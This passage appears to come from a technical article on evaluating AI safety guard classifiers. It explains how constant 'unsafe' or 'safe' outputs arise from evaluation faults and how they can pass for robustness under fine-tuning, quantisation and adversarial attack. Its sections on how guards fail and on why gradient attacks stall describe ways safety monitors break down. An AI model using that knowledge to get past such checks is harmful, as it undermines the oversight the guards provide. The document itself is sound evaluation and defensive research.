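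$$m = (w_u - w_s)\cdot h.$$

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a float32 output layer for every analysis of margins, because in bfloat16 some margins were exactly zero and none fell between zero and the first rounding step. Evaluators who saved the model's hidden states can therefore recover the finer margins by rerunning only the output layer in float32.

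Switching to another 16-bit format may be enough to avoid most ties at the decision threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports results for two language models on income prediction. Rounding their logits to bfloat16 left 132 and 177 records exactly at the threshold, while rounding them to FP16, whose steps are eight times finer, left 10 and 26.

A guard that runs in bfloat16 gives its users coarse margins. If it separates safe from unsafe inputs only in float32, it is constant in practice until someone changes the output layer, so the counts at both precisions are worth reporting.

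### When only the labels are available

For classifiers that output labels, the simplest check is the share of outputs with the most common label, sometimes called the modal share. A modal share of 1 means every output has the same label. A lower share should be compared with the benchmark's label distribution, because if 95% of the items are unsafe, a perfect guard also gives 95% of them the same label.

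The modal share can reveal near-constant output in a model whose accuracy suggests only a weak classifier. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested MedGemma-27b-it on sorting images of colorectal tissue into nine types, where chance accuracy is 11%. One prompt asked for a probability for each type and forbade commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. With this prompt, the model's accuracy was 22% on the validation images and 27% on images from another clinical site. It put 81.15% of its readable validation answers and 75.76% of those from the other site on a single tissue type, and it never chose two of the nine types. In a pilot with 100 images, two similar prompts without descriptions of the tissue types gave modal shares of 98% and 99%, and accuracy was at chance.

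For a guard with two labels, the confusion matrix (the counts of true and false positives and negatives) is more informative than the modal share because it lets evaluators compare the share of unsafe items flagged with the share of safe items flagged. Both shares are 1 for an always-unsafe guard and 0 for an always-safe one. If they are equal at some value in between, the guard's labels vary but are unrelated to whether an item is safe.

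It is best to count these rates directly from the saved labels. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of similarity-based guardrails, describes public scoring code that estimated the rates by linear interpolation between points on the ROC curve. The code reported a false-positive rate of 0.500 for one classifier, but direct counting gave 0.015 (23 of 1,500 negatives). The same classifier caught 1,491 of 1,495 positives. Recounting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers recounted.

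Even if every item gets the same label, the guard might have given the other label to an item that was not in the sample. Suppose it gives the other label at a rate $p$. The probability of never seeing that label in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is 0.6% for 500 items. It applies only to items like those in the sample, so safe and unsafe items need separate bounds. For example, WildGuard classified all 103 texts in HarmBench correctly, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate for such texts.

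The items also have to be independent. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that labels patients' messages in Kinyarwanda as critical, urgent or routine. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated them all from nine sentences by varying the greetings and other surrounding phrases. If a classifier gave every row the same label, $3/n$ would put the bound at 0.02%, but the exact bound for nine independent items is 28%. The paper also uses a stricter two-sided calculation, which requires 368 items without a single event to bring the bound below 1%, compared with about 300 under $3/n$.

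### When only a score is available

A reader who knows the base rate and the metric can compare a published score with the floor, which is the score a constant-output classifier would get. There are two floors to check, one for always answering "unsafe" and one for always answering "safe". An exact match to four decimals is strong evidence of constant output, but a score of 0.6 against a floor of 0.5995 is weak evidence, because many ordinary classifiers have scores that round to 0.6.

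The published results for FLARE, a suite of financial tests for language models, include both exact and rounded matches to a constant-output score. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) audited FLARE's scoring code in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*. The Headlines test has 20,547 yes/no questions about financial news. The code counts an answer as "Yes" only if the whole output is exactly that word, ignoring surrounding spaces and line breaks, and counts everything else as "No". A model that never outputs exactly "Yes" gets an average F1 of 0.5995. Of the 34 published Headlines scores, nine equal 0.5995. Ten more appear as 0.6, and Cao and colleagues rightly leave those out of the count.

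Varied answers could produce 0.5995 by coincidence, but only if the share of exact "Yes" answers fell in a very narrow range around 42%. Cao and colleagues ran five of the nine models themselves, and none produced an exact "Yes". For the other four, the matching score is the only evidence. The text of the outputs would not have revealed the problem, since one run with a constant label contained 19,264 different outputs.

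Some benchmarks need a stronger baseline than a constant answer. Headlines has nine types of question, and each prompt names its type. A classifier that ignored the headline and gave the most common answer for each type would score 0.7569, and only four of the 34 published scores are higher. For a guard benchmark made from several datasets, the equivalent would be a classifier that identifies which dataset a text came from and gives that dataset's most common label.

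### Testing a score against the floor

When a score is near the floor but not equal to it, the question is whether the difference could be chance. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* uses a rule with two conditions, both of which a model must meet before its result counts as a real ability:

$$\text{accuracy} > \max(\text{chance}, \text{majority share}) + 2\,\text{SE}$$

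$$\text{balanced accuracy} > \text{chance} + 2\,\text{SE}$$

The majority share is the share of items with the commonest true label, and SE is the standard error of the score on the left. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent items it is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For balanced accuracy with recall $r$ on $n_u$ unsafe items and specificity $s$ on $n_s$ safe ones, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n_u} + \frac{s(1-s)}{n_s}}.$$

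Apart from sampling error, the accuracy condition is stricter than the balanced-accuracy condition. Let $p_i$ be the share of items with label $i$ and $r_i$ the recall on them. Accuracy is $\sum p_i r_i$, which is at most the majority share times $\sum r_i$. If accuracy is above the majority share, $\sum r_i$ must be above 1, so balanced accuracy is above chance. The reverse doesn't hold. LlamaGuard-7B, the nearly constant guard in Young's tests, had a balanced accuracy of about 0.520, above the required 0.508, but its accuracy was 0.38, below the majority share of 0.65. It fails the rule even though its labels depend on the input. The two conditions are worth reporting separately because failing only the accuracy condition often points to a badly placed threshold.

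McNemar's test makes better use of the data when item-level labels are available. It compares two classifiers on the same items and uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right. The labels of a constant classifier are known in advance, so it can serve as one of the two. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the guard gets right and $c$ the number that only the constant gets right. If neither is better, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and

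$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Against an always-unsafe classifier, $b$ is the number of safe items the guard passes and $c$ the number of unsafe items it misses, so both come straight from the confusion matrix. When $b+c$ is small, an exact binomial calculation is better. Suppose a benchmark has 300 unsafe and 200 safe items, and a guard flags everything except ten of the safe ones. Its accuracy is 0.62 against a floor of 0.60, too small a lead for the two-standard-error rule. But all ten disagreements favour the guard, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.002. The guard is nearly constant, and the few labels that differ are informative.

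Cao and colleagues applied both kinds of test to FLARE. They ran six open-weight models on four tasks, with two prompt formats and four limits on output length, for a total of 192 cells. They then compared the 95% interval around each accuracy with the majority share. Only 15 cells were clearly above the majority share, all on Financial PhraseBank; 24 were inconclusive and 153 were clearly below. All 15 remained above it after a correction for the 192 comparisons. They also ran McNemar's test on the 24 cells from one configuration. The model was significantly worse than the constant classifier in 19 of these and significantly better in one, Qwen2.5-7B on PhraseBank ($b = 264$, $c = 100$, $\chi^2 \approx 74$).

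Not all of the 177 cells that failed to beat the floor are constant classifiers. In 103 of the 153 cells below the floor, the code could read a label from fewer than 90% of the outputs, and it counted the rest as wrong. Other models answered every item but performed poorly. Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered every item in a task about whether a share price will rise or fall, and its accuracy was 0.5407. A constant answer on that task scores either 0.5809 or 0.4191, so Hermes-3 must have given both answers.

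Cao and colleagues use a different Hermes-3 result as their example of a model that answers but scores below the majority share. Hermes-3 scored 0.3450 on German credit, where the majority share is 0.6600. This example is less convincing because always giving the minority label would get 68 of the 200 items right, and Hermes-3 got 69. Its labels may well have been nearly constant, and only the confusion matrix could show whether they were.

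### Automatic checks

People who train many models will want to automate the check for constant output, and Bayizere's experience suggests how an automated check can fail. His first acceptance test required only that a model catch at least 95% of critical messages. One model passed with a recall of 0.9749, even though it labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages critical and correctly labelled only 0.83% of them. The test rejected another model that used all three labels and had a higher macro F1.

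Bayizere had written a separate check for this kind of failure. It raised an alarm if recall on critical messages was at least 0.9 and precision was below 0.5. The model's precision was 0.5337, so the check raised no alarm. But a classifier that labeled all critical and urgent messages as critical, and no others, would have a precision of $8{,}962/16{,}755 = 0.5349$, the critical share of the two groups. The model's precision was slightly lower than that. It still recognized routine messages, so its output was constant only across the two labels that mattered most.

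Fixing the cutoff at 0.5 was a mistake because the precision of a guard that always answers "unsafe" equals the share of unsafe items in the evaluation set. On R-Judge, such a guard would have a precision of 0.527, so the same check would miss it. The check can also misclassify a good guard as constant-output. On a benchmark where 10% of items are unsafe, a guard that catches 95% of them and flags 12% of the safe ones has a precision of 0.47. That is below the cutoff, although always answering "unsafe" would give a precision of 0.10.

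Bayizere's replacement computes the merged precision from each evaluation set and requires a model to exceed it by 0.10, a margin he calls a placeholder. He also requires a macro F1 above 2/3. With three labels, a model that never gets one of them right has an F1 of 0 on that label, so its macro F1 can be at most 2/3. This condition guarantees little, because a model with a macro F1 of 0.672 could still have an F1 of 0.016 on one label.

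Another of Bayizere's detectors looked for the confusion matrix under the wrong name in the results file. It would have reported "no collapse" for every model, including collapsed ones. It now stops with an error if it can't find the matrix, and any similar check should do the same.

### Finding the cause

Once a result looks constant, the next step is to find out whether the evaluation or the model is at fault. A quick first test is to run a few obviously safe and obviously unsafe prompts through both the evaluation's code and the developer's example code. If the model separates them in the developer's code but not in the evaluation's, the evaluation is probably at fault.

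Users have reported several such cases on public forums. In *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de complained that a Llama Guard model labelled requests for help making bombs "safe", then found that the template had been applied wrongly. In *Given example code results in S1*, MarktHart reported that the official example for Llama Guard 2 labelled its own harmless text as violent crime. The developers traced the error to how the example built the prompt, although switching to float16 also gave the right label and might have suggested a rounding problem. In *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user described images that the model flagged on a local machine but always labelled "safe" through a server. The user suspected that the server was not processing the images, which could be checked by logging the server's inputs.

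The log should contain the tokens the model received, after truncation and with the template filled in. If 500 different prompts all produce the same input, the problem arises before the model runs. Converting the tokens back to text also shows whether the prompt and the final instruction are present. In one fault Bayizere found, a model folder without its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) loaded without an error, and every word became an unknown token. The model then gave the same answer to everything, with normal-looking probabilities, and Bayizere at first thought the model had collapsed. Only this kind of check exposes the fault, and his software now checks the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens.

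Blank input is another useful control. Sinhal and colleagues replaced their tissue images with plain grey ones and found that the restrictive prompt made MedGemma assign zero probability to all nine tissue types. MedGemma had given the same response to about 7% of the real validation images, mostly of the two types with the least visible texture. A guard that gives an empty prompt the same margin as every benchmark item may not be receiving the items.

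Evaluators need to read the outputs as well as the inputs. On FLARE's German credit task, EuroLLM-9B scored the floor of 0.6600, which tied for the highest accuracy in the configuration that Cao and colleagues used for McNemar's test. In 99.5% of its outputs, the parser took the label from a restatement of the question, always picking the first option listed. Across the six models and four tasks, about three-quarters of the outputs scored this way also named an option outside the restatement, and in most of those, that option differed from the label the parser recorded. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 named no option in any of its 200 outputs. Cao and colleagues scored it 0, but FLARE's code, which gives unreadable answers a default label, scored the same outputs 0.6600.

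If the inputs and the parser are sound, a different template may help. Sinhal and colleagues removed the sentence that forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer, and accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points on both sets of images. The modal share fell to 21% and 26%. To see this improvement, they had to raise the output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the model now wrote long explanations and only about one answer in ten was readable at the lower limit. The effect also depends on the model, so a template that works well for one guard may not suit another. Switching from a prompt that asked for the three most likely types to the restrictive prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 21 points on a sample of the validation images, but lowered that of three other models by only 3 to 4 points.

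If a classifier always outputs the same label, a threshold sweep can test whether its margins are still informative by recomputing the labels at every possible threshold. Any useful threshold should then be checked on items outside the sweep. The sweep won't reveal a useful threshold if the code has read the wrong tokens, so the controls and logs should be checked first.

The last test is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the guard's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new prompts while the guard's labels stay constant, the hidden states contain the information but the guard fails to turn it into a verdict. If the probe fails, the information has probably been lost earlier. A probe can also fail because it is faulty, so the ternary-model study first tested its probe on artificial data, where it scored 100% when the answer was present and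 about chance when it was absent.

Hossain and colleagues appear to have found both kinds of failure after fine-tuning guards on 2,000 harmless examples. They measured the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and benign prompts, relative to the spread within each group. In Granite Guardian this separation fell to 0.00. In WildGuard it rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while the refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, so the damage seems to be in how the model used the information. The refusal rates come from keyword matching on only 20 prompts, so 5% is a single refusal. Identical inputs or a numerical error would also produce a separation of 0.00, so the Granite result would be more convincing if it were reported with the logged inputs.

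### One cell from start to finish

Suppose a guard has a reported F1 of 0.750 on a benchmark of 300 unsafe and 200 safe prompts. The base rate of unsafe prompts is 0.6, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of $2(0.6)/1.6 = 0.750$. A guard with precision and recall of 0.75 would get the same score.

The saved labels show that the guard flagged all 500 prompts, so its modal share is 1. The upper bound on the rate at which it passes safe prompts like these is 3/200, or 1.5%. McNemar's test can't be used to compare the guard with a constant that flags everything, because the two never disagree.

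Every probability in the results file is 1.00. The logits, saved in bfloat16, give only three distinct margins: 5.9375, 6.0000 and 6.0625. Recomputing the output layer in float32 gives 431 distinct margins, but they span only 0.15 and their AUROC is 0.53. If margins were unrelated to the labels, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.026 on this benchmark, so 0.53 is consistent with chance and a threshold sweep can't make the guard a useful classifier.

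The next step is to check the controls. With the original template, the question about rye bread gets a margin of 6.01 and the request for a pipe bomb gets 6.03. With another template, which has a much shorter safety policy, they get −6.4 and +7.7. The model can evidently tell the two prompts apart, so the length of the original policy is probably what makes the margins nearly equal. According to the log, that policy takes 505 tokens and the code keeps 512, so the guard received only the first seven tokens of each prompt. Many prompts begin with the same words, which is why 500 prompts gave only 431 distinct inputs and 431 distinct margins.

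A linear probe on these hidden states has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 because the token limit cut off part of the text before it reached the model. With the limit raised to 2,048 tokens and nothing else changed, the same probe design reaches 0.90. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was broken.

| Measurement | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|
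| Distinct inputs | 431 | 500 |
| Range of float32 margins | 0.15 | 17.5 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe prompts flagged | 300 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Safe prompts passed | 0 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| F1 | 0.750 | 0.909 |

The repaired result easily passes the two-standard-error rule, which requires an accuracy above 0.628 and a balanced accuracy above 0.529. In McNemar's test against a classifier that always outputs "unsafe", $b$ is 176 and $c$ is 30, so $\chi^2$ is about 103. The fault was in the evaluation, and the correct F1 for the cell is 0.909.

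## How constant output can be mistaken for robustness to adaptation

Companies rarely use guard models exactly as released. They may fine-tune a guard on their own data, either by updating every weight or by adding a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights trained while the originals stay frozen. They may also quantise it, storing the weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. To check whether these adaptations have damaged the guard, researchers usually run the same benchmark before and after, then report the change in score, the retention (the score after divided by the score before) or the share of labels that flipped. These measures compare the guard with its earlier version, so they don't show whether it worked before adaptation.

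### When nothing changes

If a guard labels every item unsafe both before and after an adaptation, its counts of true and false positives and negatives stay the same, and so does every metric computed from them. The score change is zero and retention is 100%, on any benchmark and at any base rate. Retention is undefined (0/0) only if the metric started at zero, as F1 does for a guard that labels every item safe. If the guard's margins are also the same for every item, AUROC stays at 0.5.

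A working guard will rarely be as stable as one that gives every input the same output, because even mild adaptation tends to push a few borderline items across the threshold. The constant guard would therefore come first in a ranking by stability.

Nearly constant guards get most of the same benefit. If a guard gives its rarer label to a share $a$ of the items before adaptation and $b$ after, and the more common label is the same both times, then at most a share $a+b$ of the labels can have flipped. The community release of LlamaGuard-7B that Young tested flagged only about 45 of 1,445 prompts. If quantisation had made it pass every prompt, about 3% of its labels would have flipped and its accuracy would have fallen from 0.380 to 0.353. It would have retained 93% of its accuracy while losing all its remaining ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

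### What a change score reports

The next table shows the retention for each kind of transition on a benchmark of 300 unsafe and 200 safe prompts. The working guard, the repaired one from the worked example, flags 270 of the unsafe prompts and passes 176 of the safe ones. The weaker guard flags 255 unsafe prompts and passes 160 safe ones.

| Before → after | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Labels flipped |
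|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working → weaker | 93.0% | 94.3% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 6–28% |
| Working → always unsafe | 67.3% | 82.5% | 56.2% | 111.1% | 41.2% |
| Working → always safe | 44.8% | 0% | 56.2% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Always unsafe → working | 148.7% | 121.2% | 178.0% | 90.0% | 41.2% |
| Always unsafe → always unsafe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always safe → always safe | 100% | undefined | 100% | undefined | 0% |
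| Always safe → always unsafe | 150.0% | undefined | 100% | undefined | 100% |

The change in score measures what people usually take it to measure only in the first row. Even there, it doesn't show how many labels flipped, since the same two scores are compatible with anywhere from 31 to 139 flips.

When a working guard starts giving a constant output, its F1 becomes whatever that constant answer scores on the benchmark. Always answering "unsafe" would lower this guard's F1 by less than a fifth, which could be mistaken for moderate degradation, and would improve its recall. If the guard was weak to begin with, F1 can rise as well. GPT-4.1-nano had an F1 of about 0.49 on R-Judge, where always answering "unsafe" gets 0.69, so an adaptation that destroyed its ability to tell safe from unsafe could produce a retention of 141%.

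The reverse change, from constant output to a working classifier, normally raises the score. But a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts measures only recall, which falls from 100% to 90%, so the improvement looks like a decline.

A guard that switches from always-safe to always-unsafe reverses every decision it makes. If $\pi$ is the fraction of unsafe examples, its accuracy goes from $1-\pi$ to $\pi$, a change of $2\pi-1$, which is zero on a benchmark that is half unsafe. Its balanced accuracy doesn't change at any base rate. On a half-unsafe benchmark, neither metric would reveal that a guard that had blocked nothing now blocked everything. The flip rate detects this switch but misses a guard that keeps giving the same constant label, which is the more common worry.

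Subtracting the floor $f$ from both scores helps:

$$R_f = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - f}{S_{\text{before}} - f}.$$

This ratio is 0 for a guard whose score falls to the floor, and 0/0 for one whose score started there. "Undefined" describes the second guard better than 100% does. The ratio is meaningful only if the first score was above the floor, and it is very noisy if that score was only just above.

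### The ternary model

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* reports real results of this kind. The researchers took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general language model with 752 million parameters, and restricted the weights in its linear layers to three values. They trained the resulting model, Cloe, on 72.4 million tokens to recover some of the lost performance, then compared it with the original model, the teacher. They report retention on 27 tests of general language tasks such as reading, grammar and commonsense, none of which requires a safety verdict. The study is therefore evidence about how retention behaves, but it provides little evidence about how guard models respond to compression.

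| Test | Teacher | Cloe | Floor | Retention | Retention above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 66.0% | 54.7% | 27.0% | 83% | 71% |
| RACE (reading) | 38.3% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 89% | 58% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.0% | 59.3% | 51.7% | 67% | 21% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 38.5% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 70% | below 0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 100% | undefined |
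| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 36.5% | 36.5% | 63.5% | 100% | not meaningful |
| CB (entailment) | 8.9% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 540% | not meaningful |

The floor here is the majority share or chance, whichever is higher, and the last column is calculated from the others.

On BoolQ, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), Cloe gave every item the same label. Its accuracies were 62.7%, 69.7% and 65.7%, which equal the share of items in each task's majority class. The teacher had the same three scores, so retention is 100% on each task. Since the scores match, the teacher presumably gave a single label on each task too.

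Four more tests show 100% retention. On QNLI, WiC, WNLI and WSC, both models scored 49.0%, 48.7%, 43.7% and 36.5% respectively. The majority shares are 51.0%, 51.3%, 56.3% and 63.5%, so each score equals the minority share, which is what a model gets by always giving the rarer of two labels. Constant output is again an inference, this time for both models. Varied answers could produce one such match by chance, but they are very unlikely to produce matches to one decimal place for both models on all four tests.

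CB's 540% has a different cause. CB has three labels, so random guessing would get about a third of the items right, but the teacher got only 8.9%, perhaps because it kept giving a rare label. Cloe's score was just under the share of items with the most common label. Dividing it by the teacher's score made a weak result look like a fivefold improvement.

The study's headline figure is a mean retention of 77.1% over the ten tests on which Cloe passed the two-standard-error rule. Adding BoolQ, MRPC and CoLA would raise it to 82.4%, and also adding the other four 100% results would raise it to 86.5%. The mean over all 27 tests is about 104%, which would suggest that cutting the weights to three values had slightly improved the model. But Cloe's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 3.1 times the teacher's on WikiText-2, a standard sample of ordinary text, and 12.1 times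 on LAMBADA, another text dataset.

Even the 77.1% figure somewhat overstates what Cloe retained, because ordinary retention includes the accuracy that a constant answer would get. Mean retention on the same ten tests is about 49% when only accuracy above that floor is counted. On SST-2, Cloe kept two-thirds of the teacher's accuracy but only a fifth of its advantage over a constant answer.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the researchers first asked for the letter of the right answer. Cloe answered "A" to 98.6% of the 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%, while the teacher scored 44.72%, so retention was about 51%. The researchers rightly distrusted this score and switched to comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Cloe then scored 27.3% and the teacher 27.0%, both below the floor of 31.7%, and retention rose to 101%. The new method stopped Cloe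 from answering "A" almost every time, but it also lowered the teacher's score to about the same as Cloe's.

A linear probe on the hidden states supports the first figure more than the second. The probe recovered 43.76% of the right answers from the teacher and about 26% from Cloe, where chance is 25%. Further fine-tuning cut Cloe's share of "A" answers to 48%, but its accuracy only reached 24.31%, which is still no better than chance.

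Cloe could still learn, though. In a single run, it reached 89.8% after fine-tuning on SST-2, which was 95.6% of the score of a teacher given the same training. A constant label on one test is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do after more training.

### When adaptation destroys a working classifier

If a guard works before adaptation, a collapse usually shows in its score and is hard to mistake for robustness. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning on harmless data and none afterwards, a retention of zero.

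Other measures from the same experiment are easier to misread. Granite Guardian's compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts to which it gave harmful content, was 0% both before and after fine-tuning. But the number of its 20 outputs classed as "ambiguous", meaning they neither refused nor complied, rose from three to 20. LlamaGuard-3 even appeared to benefit from the fine-tuning, because it refused one prompt before and three after, a retention of 300%. But the separation between harmful and benign prompts in its hidden states fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

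Hossain and colleagues interpret Granite Guardian's ambiguous outputs as incoherent text produced by a complete collapse. A constant verdict is a different failure, in which the guard blocks everything or passes everything. The effect of unreadable output depends on the software around the guard. An application would block every prompt if it blocks whatever isn't labelled "safe", and none if it blocks only what is labelled "unsafe". Scoring code that fills in a default label would give a guard with unreadable output the floor score.

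Some of the ambiguous outputs may also have been readable. Guards are trained to write verdicts, and "unsafe" is neither an ordinary refusal nor harmful content, so a keyword search could easily label a correct verdict as ambiguous. This might be why 90% of the unmodified LlamaGuard-3's outputs were already labeled ambiguous. Searching the outputs for verdict words and counting each one would settle the question.

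### Incoherent answers and automated judges

Incoherent output also causes problems when a guard judges another model's replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general models with LoRA on several harmless datasets. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3 judge the replies. One of the fine-tuning datasets was ARC, which contains school science questions whose correct answers are single letters.

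Training on ARC, a set of school science questions, raised the share of replies judged harmful from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-8B. When the researchers read replies from the least coherent versions, they found that the models had carried the ARC format over to the safety questions and were answering with single characters. Llama Guard had judged many of these replies unsafe, although a lone "C" gives no help to someone planning a crime. The researchers concluded that Llama Guard had misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

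The error also affects estimates of how well a remedy works. SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training, lowered Qwen-4B's rate on ARC from 48.7% to 4.5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that SafeLoRA also made the Llama models' replies more coherent. If it did the same for Qwen-4B, some of the 44-point improvement came from the judge having more coherent replies to score.

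A different judge could just as easily have labeled every single-letter reply safe, which would have made the fine-tuned models look perfectly robust. The study's second judge, which measures compliance instead of harm, produced results that differed from Llama Guard's in some cases. For example, when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, its harmful-reply rate fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while its compliance rate rose.

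Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies, computed by a second language model, next to any safety score. This would expose the single-letter replies, but not a model that had learned to answer everything with the same polite refusal, because that refusal is fluent. Evaluators would need to ask harmless questions to catch that model.

### Drift that makes the labels random

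A classifier can also lose all ability to tell safe from unsafe text while its output still varies. Some safety classifiers are small models that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a larger language model uses to represent text. If the developer updates the larger model, the embeddings change and the classifier may no longer classify them correctly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) by training a toxicity classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and adding noise to the embeddings in the test set.

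The classifier's AUC began between 0.85 and 0.90 and fell to 0.4975, no better than chance, with noise of $\sigma = 0.028$. Dividing the final AUC by the starting AUC would still give a retention of 55–59%, because chance performance is an AUC of 0.5, not 0. The average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier gave 38.4% of the test items a wrong label with a confidence above 0.8.

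The classifier computes its margin as $w \cdot z + b$ for an embedding $z$. Noise $\varepsilon$ adds $w \cdot \varepsilon$, which differs for every item, raising some margins and lowering others. The predicted labels therefore become close to random, but the margins don't shrink, and large margins mean high confidence. The modal share would stay near one half and the range of the margins would stay wide, so neither check for constant output would detect the problem, though testing on labelled items would reveal it at once.

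It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift and caution that real updates may behave differently. Their formula also adds independent noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ to each of 896 dimensions. The total length of the noise is therefore $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with an embedding length of 1, which gives a shift of about 31 degrees rather than the roughly one degree they describe. A classifier's failure is less surprising after a shift that large.

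They also moved every embedding in one fixed direction, which by their formula adds nearly the same amount to every margin. That could easily produce a constant label, but it should leave the ranking almost intact, so it is puzzling that they report an AUC near chance for this kind of drift too.

### Why an always-unsafe guard seems immune to attack

A constant guard can also look robust when an attacker adapts the input instead of the model. A common definition of robustness requires a guard's label to stay the same when someone rewrites a harmful prompt, for instance by adding a fictional frame or encoding the words. A constant guard meets this definition for every rewriting. Many automated attacks also search for a successful input by following the gradient of the guard's score, which is how the score changes with small changes to the input. If the score is also constant, the gradient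 is zero, so the search has no direction to follow and fails however long it runs.

The attack success rate counts only harmful prompts, so a guard that always answers "unsafe" scores a perfect 0%, as QGuard did on all six of Zhang and colleagues' attack sets. A guard that always answers "safe" scores 100%, the worst possible result, but it would also look perfectly robust in a study that reported only the drop in detection under attack, because its detection rate is zero both before and after.

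The possibility of constant output makes some claims about repaired guards hard to assess. Hossain and colleagues propose a fine-tuning penalty that protects the directions in a guard's hidden states that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. For WildGuard, they report that ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6%. They attribute the improvement to a sharper boundary between harmful and benign prompts, and the separation in the hidden states did rise, from 0.97 to 1.08. But in the test on 20 harmful prompts, the protected WildGuard refused only four and gave ambiguous outputs for the other 16, while the original refused seven. An attack also fails if the output is meaningless. A false-positive rate on harmless prompts and a count of readable outputs would show whether the protected guard is better.

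Conversely, a classifier that flags almost nothing does well in tests of over-refusal, which use harmless prompts that look harmful. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 classifiers on 15,000 such prompts from OR-Bench. A 400-million-parameter model with no safety training had the lowest false-alarm rate, 1.5%, compared with 2.0–2.6% for a prompted model twenty times its size. The test also included 655 toxic prompts to check for this problem. The smaller model flagged 1.2% of them, while the larger one flagged 93–95%.

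### Changing the policy instead of the prompt

All of these tests reward a guard for keeping its verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests guards that screen images on cases where the verdict has to change. Its benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 items, each pairing an image with a written safety policy. A photograph of a steak, for example, breaks a policy written for Hindu audiences but not one based on halal and kosher rules, which bans pork and alcohol. The image is the same in both items, so the guard can get both right only if it reads the policy.

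Their metric is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image and category of risk, they take every pair of items whose correct verdicts differ, and give credit for a pair only when the guard gets both sides right. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of these groups,

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts correct}}{\text{pairs in } g}.$$

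A constant guard gives both sides of a pair the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Its PSS is therefore exactly 0, whether it blocks or passes everything and regardless of how the benchmark is balanced.

Several existing models had a respectable F1 but almost no policy sensitivity (PSS). On the half of the benchmark with the more familiar policies, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9%, an accuracy of 50.0% and a PSS of 2.0%. A model that blocks everything on a benchmark that is half unsafe gets an F1 of 66.7% and an accuracy of 50%, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B was probably blocking nearly everything. Song and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 76.9% and a PSS of 72.1% over the whole benchmark.

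A PSS near zero doesn't prove that output is constant, because a guard that responds to the image but ignores the policy also gives both sides the same verdict. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B seems to do this. Its PSS was 4.0%, but its F1 was 62.4% on UnsafeBench, which has one fixed policy. Because 38.1% of UnsafeBench's items are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would give an F1 of 55.2%, and flagging items at random would give less, so the guard does respond to the images. Six of the nine models in that comparison scored below 55.2%, and their F1 on UnsafeBench doesn't show whether their output is constant.

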